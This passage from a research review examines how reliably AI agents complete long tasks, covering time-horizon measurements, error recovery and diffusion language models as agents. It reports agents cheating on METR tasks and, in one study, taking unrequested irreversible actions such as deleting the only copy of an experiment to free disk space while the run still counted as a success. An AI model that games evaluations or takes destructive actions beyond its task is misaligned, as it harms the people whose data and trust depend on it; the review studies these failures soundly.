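The usual measure for agents is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes.

By mid-2026, METR's tasks had become too short to measure the best models well. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it considered none of these figures robust. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,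 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

These results rule out the pessimistic reading of LeCun's formula. By that formula, a left-to-right agent that succeeds in half of its 100,000-token runs makes a fatal error only about once in 144,000 tokens, so either errors are extremely rare or most of them do no lasting harm.

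The time horizon doesn't measure $L$, however, because an hour of human work is not a fixed number of steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Most of METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own office work, none met the group's standard for an employee.

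Agents' failure rate may fall during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, had proposed that the rate is constant, which would make the time horizon a half-life. An agent's horizon for 80% success would then be about a third of its horizon for 50%, but Kwa and colleagues had found it to be a quarter to a sixth. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher's analysis suggested that the rate declines.

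*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this conclusion doesn't follow either. Suppose an agent fails at 50% per hour on half of all tasks and at 5% per hour on the other half. The failure rate is constant within each task, but nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so the overall success rates make the failure rate appear to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to about 8% in the fifth.

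Zhao solves this by using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate rises during a task, the pair should succeed more often than the long run, and if it falls, less often. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. The rate seemed to rise for all five of the strongest models in the first release. Results from the second release were less clear, and none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise on the tasks that METR had timed with real people.

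A rising error rate would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that earlier errors make later ones more likely. But Zhao points out that the rate could also rise because longer tasks get harder for AI faster than they do for people. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to distinguish the two explanations.

### How often agents recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on recovery. Rahman, Kim and colleagues collected 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, command-line and science tasks, and had human annotators find the first mistake in each. After that mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake.

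| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step (%) | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step (%) | 40.4 | 58.1 |
| Task solved after a mistake (%) | 72 | 19 |

The first two rows contradict the assumption of independence, since an error is 11 to 14 times as likely after another error. This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because some tasks are harder than others, and errors would cluster in the hard ones even if each were independent. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a causal effect because they inserted the errors themselves.

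The table also implies that wrong steps come in short bursts, averaging about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. Yet most runs with a mistake fail, probably because the annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time. An agent that has made a false assumption can then take sensible steps that no longer lead to the goal. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two areas, the final step looked correct.

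Recovery depended mainly on feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but often solved the task anyway, because a failing test exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no similar feedback to help them fix it. When a mistake caused no visible failure, agents caught it only about one time in seven. Small models recover even less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3-8B corrected 18.74% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in only 14.19% of the runs that contained any.

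Errors of reasoning or planning were the most common initial cause of failure, accounting for 46% of the runs that went wrong. Invalid commands and repeated actions were more common overall but usually followed from an earlier mistake. This suggests that poor execution doesn't explain all the failures, although a planning error in one run doesn't show that the model never learned to plan.

External checks do help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes, then used it to choose the best of several runs at the same task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%, but the gains on two other benchmarks were only two to three points. The method only chooses among existing runs, so it won't help if every run starts badly.

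### Tokens, plans and actions

The word "step" has so far covered three things that differ in how easily an agent can change them.

Tokens in an answer are where generation order matters most directly, because some diffusion models can still rewrite them and left-to-right models can't.

Steps in a written plan are easier to change. An agent can start its plan for the online shop with the final state, work backward to see that it must stop new orders, and rewrite the plan if it finds a problem. A left-to-right model can also revise its plan by writing a new version below the old one. Until the agent acts, a bad plan wastes only time and computation.

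An agent's actions happen in sequence, and some are irreversible. If the agent deletes the old database before checking the copy, generating more tokens can't undo the deletion, whether the model wrote the command from left to right or filled it in from both ends. The agent also can't see the result of an action before taking it. A diffusion model could fill in the tenth action before the first, but it would have to guess the results of the first nine.

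Rahman and colleagues looked for harmful actions in all their runs, including those that solved the task. They found 65, none of which the task required. The agent took 97% of these actions without acknowledging any risk, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then completed its task, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

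This is a small number of actions for 2,518 runs, and the two AI judges that reviewed them often disagreed about what counted as unsafe. Still, the compounding-error formula can't describe such cases, because the task succeeds and the damage is elsewhere. These cases also limit what retrying can do. A developer can run an agent five times in separate copies of a test environment and keep the best result, but can't do that when the agent is moving a live shop. The agent or its supervisor has to catch an irreversible mistake before the action, without the error message from the environment that agents depend on.

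### Acting for the sake of later states

Goal-directed behaviour means choosing an early action to bring about a later state, as when the agent stops new orders so that the copied database will be complete. Agents seem to find this harder than reacting to problems. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors. They had more trouble completing multi-stage preparations when no error prompted them, and they tended to overlook details they had read early on. Either weak lookahead or poor use of a long context could explain this. *ASIWorld*, Rahman and colleagues' study and METR's measurements don't vary generation order, so they can't show whether it causes the failures.

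The path-star experiments link generation order to goal-directed behaviour most directly, because the right first node depends entirely on where the path has to end. They show that training on correct answers in forward order can leave a model unable to choose that node. But they give little reason to expect a diffusion model to make a better agent. Trainin and colleagues' diffusion models lost their advantage when they had to produce only the first node, and an agent that chooses one action per turn faces the same problem. If the agent writes a plan first, a diffusion model can start from the goal, but so can a left-to-right model that reasons.

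The Sudoku results show less about goal-directed behaviour because the cells have no order in time, filling one has no effect on the world, and a model that starts with the easiest cell doesn't need to look ahead. The model learns to find a convenient order, which an agent can do when writing a plan but not when carrying it out. The reversal curse limits which facts a model can recall, so it affects an agent's choices only when they depend on a fact the model fails to recall.

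There is also evidence that left-to-right models can choose early steps to suit later ones. Some choose words that set up a rhyme, though only within a single line. With written reasoning, GPT-5 solved a planning problem that took well over a thousand steps. Such problems are still much easier than acting in the world, because their rules are known and nothing unexpected happens.

A model can plan only a limited distance ahead without written reasoning, but this is weak evidence that an agent built on it can't pursue distant goals, because the agent can write out its reasoning, keep notes and read them later. The same limit suggests that an agent's longer plans probably have to be written out, which gives developers some chance of spotting a harmful plan before the agent acts on it.

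## Diffusion models as agents

Diffusion models appeal to agent developers mainly because of their speed. An agent calls its model at least once for every action, so a model that fills in several tokens per pass could shorten the whole task. The puzzle results also raised hopes that filling in an answer in any order would improve planning. So far, their speed has carried over to agents better than their skill at puzzles.

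### Small models without agent training

*The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. Lu and colleagues gave six models 134 household tasks, 90 science experiments and 112 grid navigation tasks, all in text-based simulations. The models had up to 30 turns per task, and on each turn they wrote a short thought and then an action. A separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), tested whether the models could call software tools in an exact format.

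Qwen3-8B and Ministral 8B generate from left to right. The other four models are diffusion models, including dLLM-Var 8B, a version of LLaDA 8B with extra training that lets it end its output at any length. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The single-turn calls column covers the "Live" part of BFCL.

| Model | Household | Science | Grid | Average of the three | Single-turn tool calls | Multi-turn tool tasks |
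|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 78.0 | 12.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 45.5 | 13.3 | 36.6 | 31.8 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 5.2 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Dream 7B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| dLLM-Var 8B | 0.7 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 34.1 | 0 |

The diffusion models rarely came close to finishing a task. On average, LLaDA completed 16.4% of each task and the other three about 9%, compared with 62.1% for Qwen. Their scores of zero on multi-turn tool tasks are weaker evidence of a gap, because Qwen solved only 12.5% of those.

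Some of the credit the diffusion models got was undeserved. Fast-dLLM scored 15.0% overall on BFCL, almost entirely from requests where the right response was to call no tool. It was marked correct on 99% of those, apparently because the scoring program didn't recognize its garbled output as tool calls.

### Repeated actions and malformed calls

In the simulated worlds, the diffusion models got stuck in loops, repeating the same action three or more times in a row, much more often than the left-to-right models did. In one household task, Fast-dLLM had to cool a pan and put it on the countertop. It went to cabinet 1 to look for the pan and found a bowl and a plate. It then wrote the same thought and command again, got the response that nothing had happened, and repeated them once more on the next turn.

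When calling tools, the diffusion models often got the format wrong. A user asked for the song "Shape of You", and the correct call was

`play_spotify_song(query="Shape of You")`

Fast-dLLM's call began

`play_spotify_song(query',':': 'Shape of You',`

It had picked the right tool and the right song, but no program could read the result. LLaDA more often left out parameters or their values.

### Attempted repairs

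Lu and colleagues tried several ways to improve the diffusion models' performance. Changing how the models decode helped a lot with tool calls. On single-turn calls, Deferred Commitment Decoding raised Fast-dLLM from 0% to 30.7%, and two other methods raised Dream from 1.5% to 31.4% and 34.3%. The same changes helped much less in the simulated worlds. Fast-dLLM improved from 3.3% to 10.4% on the household tasks but solved none of the science tasks, and Dream never got above 10% in any of the three worlds.

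Advice from a left-to-right model barely helped. dLLM-Var solved one of the 134 household tasks by itself and three when Qwen3-8B commented on its progress after every step.

Lu and colleagues also tried to repair 100 tool-call outputs with simple programs that cut off repetitive endings, extracted the first complete bracketed expression and fixed a common syntax error. Only 21 of the outputs then had valid syntax, and 14 were correct.

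### Where diffusion models helped

The diffusion models did better when they assisted a left-to-right agent. In one experiment, the agent could see only its last two interactions and a summary of everything earlier, which a second model updated every five steps. Without a summary, Qwen solved 28.4% of the tasks in the simulated worlds. With summaries by another copy of Qwen it solved 34.9%, and with summaries by LLaDA 40.5%. Ministral also improved with LLaDA's summaries, from 24.4% to 31.9%, though its own summaries were slightly better at 33.7%. (Qwen solved 45.0% when it could see the full history, so even the best summaries lost something it needed.)

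When judging whether an agent was stuck, a diffusion model stopped fewer hopeless runs than a left-to-right model, but it also cut short fewer runs that were still making progress. In the multi-turn tool tasks, LLaDA and Dream were fairly good at selecting relevant tools for a left-to-right agent, though left-to-right models were better. Fast-dLLM and dLLM-Var made results worse when used to correct the format of the agent's calls.

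### Does parallel filling explain the failures?

Lu and colleagues attribute both failures to how diffusion models generate text. They argue that filling in tokens in parallel makes later tokens depend less on earlier ones, and that bidirectional attention reduces the influence of each new observation.

This is a plausible explanation for the malformed calls. A tool call is full of brackets and quotation marks that have to match, and tokens filled in during the same pass may not. The large gains from new decoding methods also fit. (Lu and colleagues add that diffusion models refine continuous representations before turning them into tokens, but that doesn't describe the four models they tested, which fill in masked tokens directly.)

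The explanation works less well for the loops, because a repeated command is consistent with itself and text already in the prompt is among the safest to copy in parallel. The success of LLaDA's summaries also weakens the claim about attention. If bidirectional attention kept a model from taking in new observations, it should have made the summaries worse too.

No experiment in the study tests the explanation directly by holding a model fixed and changing only the number of tokens it fills per pass. Besides generation order, the two groups of models differ in developer and training data, and the left-to-right models may have had more training in tool use. Qwen2.5 7B would have been a better comparison for Dream, because Dream's developers built it from that model. *DiffRetriever* (2026), a study of document retrieval, compares the two for this reason.

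All six models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap between them, but larger diffusion models might do better. Lu and colleagues didn't train any of the models for these tasks, and they turned off Qwen's thinking mode to keep its responses fast. As the previous section described, left-to-right models that answer without reasoning also tend to repeat their own earlier errors, and reasoning removed that tendency. A diffusion model that reasons at length might likewise stop getting stuck in loops.

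### The same agent training for both kinds of model

In *DLLM Agent*, Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed one of these differences by training both kinds of model on the same agent runs. They fine-tuned a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, both 7-billion-parameter models from Huawei's openPangu family. They then had each search the web for answers to 110 difficult questions in Chinese, using the same tools, prompts and limits.

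Both agents answered 15.5% of the questions correctly. The diffusion agent took fewer turns (13.0 versus 14.8) and finished more than 30% sooner, but it produced at least one unreadable tool call in 6.4% of its runs, compared with 1.9% for the left-to-right agent. Training on agent runs seems to have closed the overall gap without eliminating unreadable calls, although these questions are very different from Lu and colleagues' household tasks.

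Both earlier failures reappeared in one run. The question described a song indirectly and asked where the singer's best-known female student came from. The diffusion agent identified the song and the singer, but then made tool-call errors while looking up the student, got stuck in a loop and ran out of context.

Zhen and colleagues also report that the diffusion agent did better when an answer had to satisfy several independent conditions (24.0% against 12.0%) or when the agent had to reconcile conflicting evidence (26.7% against 13.3%). The left-to-right agent did better on chains in which each fact leads to the next (20.0% against 10.0%). These differences could easily be chance, because each agent answered only 17 questions correctly in total and the percentages imply differences of three, two and four questions. If the pattern is real, it would fit the Sudoku results.

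Even this comparison doesn't isolate generation order. The diffusion model generated text in blocks, and its fine-tuning included an ordinary next-token loss to preserve its ability to write from left to right.

### Asking whether an action still explains the task

Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, looked for the cause of the loops. Their hypothesis is that a diffusion model gives too much probability to actions that already appear in its context, and that the excess doesn't depend on the task. Let $u$ be the task, $s$ the history so far and $a$ a possible next action. If $\mu$ is the probability that an undistorted model would give the action, the actual model gives

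$$\pi(a\mid s,u)\;\propto\; e^{\varepsilon(s,a)}\,\mu(a\mid s,u),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the distortion. The sign $\propto$ means that, for each task, the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

To test whether a model's tendency to repeat actions depends on its goal, researchers collected 208 household situations in which an agent was repeating itself, and replaced the task in each with ten others. For each version, they measured whether the model preferred the repeated action or a sensible alternative. LLaDA's preference changed in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 44.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLaDA, because Qwen had chosen the alternatives to suit the original task. Still, LLaDA's choice of action clearly depends too little on its goal. Whether to open the same cabinet again, for example, should depend on what the agent is looking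 for.

The proposed remedy turns the question round. Instead of asking which action is likely given the task, it asks how likely the task is given the action. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(u\mid s,a)=\frac{p(u\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,u)}{\sum_{u'}p(u'\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,u')}.$$

The factor $e^{\varepsilon(s,a)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

Suppose an agent can either return to the cabinet or try the fridge, and its task is equally likely to concern a pan or a bowl. An undistorted model would return to the cabinet 20% of the time for the pan and 60% for the bowl. If the distortion multiplies the weight of returning by six, these figures become 60% and 90%, so the agent usually returns whatever its task. The reverse score of an action is the probability of the task given that action. For the pan task, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 40% for the cabinet and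 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% for the fridge, so the reverse score favours the fridge.

The model proposes up to 20 actions. For each one, the method hides random words in the task description and measures how well the model can fill them in from the history and that action. The method is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. A masked diffusion model can do this without further training because it has learned to fill in gaps anywhere in a text.

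Qiu and colleagues compared reverse scoring with two baselines. One, which Lu and colleagues used, takes the first valid action. The other also scores several candidates, but in the usual direction. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two temperatures. iLLaDA is a newer version of LLaDA with more training.

| Model and tasks | First valid action | Forward score | Reverse score |
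|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, household | 7.6 | 8.2 | 14.2 |
| LLaDA, science | 3.9 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| LLaDA, grid | 14.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| iLLaDA, household | 5.1 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| iLLaDA, science | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| iLLaDA, grid | 10.4 | 8.5 | 18.0 |

Reverse scoring also gave the fewest repeated actions in every setting. On a fourth set of tasks, text adventure games, no method solved more than 1.7%. Even with the gains from reverse scoring, the diffusion models remain far behind Qwen3-8B, which solved 76.1% of the household tasks in Lu and colleagues' test. Scoring 20 candidates, each with 64 masked copies of the task, also takes 1,280 evaluations per action, which gives up much of the speed that makes diffusion models attractive.

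The theory has two weak points. First, it assumes that the model's forward and reverse probabilities obey Bayes' rule, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is an idealization. Yao's measurements suggest that it's a poor one for LLaDA models, since their probabilities for the same text depend on the order of scoring. Second, the reverse score rewards actions that are specific to one task, even if they aren't useful. For example, trying to cool the pan clearly identifies the task, but it doesn't help if the agent hasn't found the pan yet.

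Qiu and colleagues trace the distortion to adaptive decoding, building on Ni and colleagues' argument about postponed words. They suggest that the model postpones choosing its next action. The failed action is already in the context and easy to copy, so the surrounding text has determined the choice by the time the model returns to it.

The paper's own test of LLaDA's preferences counts against this account. The test scored fixed actions under random masks, without adaptive decoding, and the model still preferred the failed action in nearly every task. The bias therefore seems to be in what the network has learned, whatever order it fills the tokens in. Forcing the model to write its actions from left to right would test this more directly, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

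### Writing a plan and patching it

A diffusion model has little opportunity to use its freedom over generation order when an agent chooses one action at a time. In *PLAN-AND-PATCH* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the diffusion model first writes a complete plan with a label on every step. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, then carries out the steps. If the plan fails, Qwen3-8B uses the record of what happened to select the steps that seem to be at fault. The diffusion model blanks out those steps and fills them in again, keeping the text before and after them fixed, and the agent starts the task over.

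The two planners are more closely matched than those Lu and colleagues compared. The diffusion planner, DreamReasoner-8B, and the left-to-right planner, another copy of Qwen3-8B, descend from the same base model. Both were trained on the same plans and repairs for the household and crafting tasks. They had no special training for the travel and scheduling problems, where repair meant filling gaps in correct plans. The table gives success rates in percent.

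| Task | Diffusion planner | Left-to-right planner |
|---|---|---|
| Household, new plan | 44.0 | 45.5 |
| Household, repair | 14.3 | 17.5 |
| Crafting, new plan | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| Crafting, repair | 24.5 | 30.6 |
| Travel and scheduling, new plan | 33.0 | 48.6 |
| Travel and scheduling, repair | 53.7 | 27.0 |

Planning first solved more tasks than choosing actions one at a time, which solved 38.1% of the household tasks and 48.0% of the crafting tasks. After training, the two planners were about equally good, but the diffusion planner was faster. It took an average of 14.3 seconds to write a household plan, compared with 23.3 for the other planner, and 21.7 seconds to write a crafting plan, compared with 40.2. Because it wrote these plans from left to right in blocks of only four tokens, the results provide little evidence about free generation order.

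(Kumar and colleagues also report that planning and repair together solve about 60% of the household tasks with either planner. That figure matches the success rate of repairs in which a judge with access to a correct plan had selected the faulty steps. With the rates in the table, the total would be nearer 52% for diffusion and 55% for left to right.)

The diffusion planner's one clear win, on travel and scheduling repairs, came entirely from trip planning, where it succeeded 93.3% of the time against 35.7%. On meeting schedules the two planners were about level, at 18.1% and 19.2%. Kumar and colleagues compare the trip result to the path-star task, in which diffusion models fill in a path from the goal, but one of their examples suggests a more mundane reason. The plan had a gap just before the word "Mykonos", and the next line said to visit Mykonos. The diffusion planner correctly filled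 in the day and the flight from Vienna, while Qwen copied the whole next line into the gap and left a stray "Mykonos" after it. Qwen's error has little to do with finding a route and more to do with fitting text into a gap, which diffusion models learn to do throughout masked training.

The advantage in repairing failed plans also depended on the plans' format. When Kumar and colleagues retrained both planners to write household plans as numbered prose, the left-to-right planner repaired 55.1% of the failed plans and the diffusion planner repaired 21.3%.

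Long plans were harder still for the diffusion planner. On science tasks whose reference plans averaged 27 steps, only 34.3% of its plans were complete enough for a program to read, against 73.8% for the left-to-right planner. For plans of 28 steps or more, its share fell below 10%. Nearly all the rejected plans from both planners hit the length limit before they were finished, and typically 93% of the steps in the diffusion planner's rejected plans were duplicates. The diffusion planner wrote these plans before taking any action, so ignoring feedback from the environment can't fully explain its tendency to repeat itself.

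### Larger diffusion models

Larger diffusion models with more suitable training do much better. Lu and colleagues' diffusion models scored at most 34.1% on the single-turn part of BFCL. On the same part, Bie and colleagues report 75.4% for their 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 and 67.6% for Ling-flash-2.0, a left-to-right model from the same developer. LLaDA2.0's score is evidence against the idea that diffusion models are generally unable to write valid tool calls.

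In July 2026, inclusionAI released a later version designed for agents, *LLaDA2.2-flash*. It can delete and insert tokens while it generates, so it can correct a malformed tool call before sending it. The developer trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns of tool use. The table compares it with the left-to-right Ling-2.6-flash. The SWE-bench tests involve fixing problems in real software, and the other three involve using tools.

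| Benchmark | LLaDA2.2-flash | Ling-2.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.1 | 31.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 25.0 | 33.7 |
| τ²-Bench | 80.3 | 76.4 |
| MCP-Atlas | 46.2 | 41.1 |
| BFCL, version 4 | 60.8 | 66.8 |

These are the developer's own figures, and some of the comparisons are inexact. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models ran in different agent software, which may account for part of the 12-point gap. The diffusion model also scored lower on the Pro and Multilingual versions, where both models used the same software. But it was much faster, producing 485 tokens per second on SWE-bench Pro compared with the left-to-right model's 283, even though the left-to-right model used multi-token prediction to speed up its output.

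The improvement over Lu and colleagues' results could come from model size, agent training or the ability to edit, since all three changed together. Free generation order is a less likely cause, because the model writes in blocks of 32 tokens, which may be long enough for a tool call but not for a long plan.
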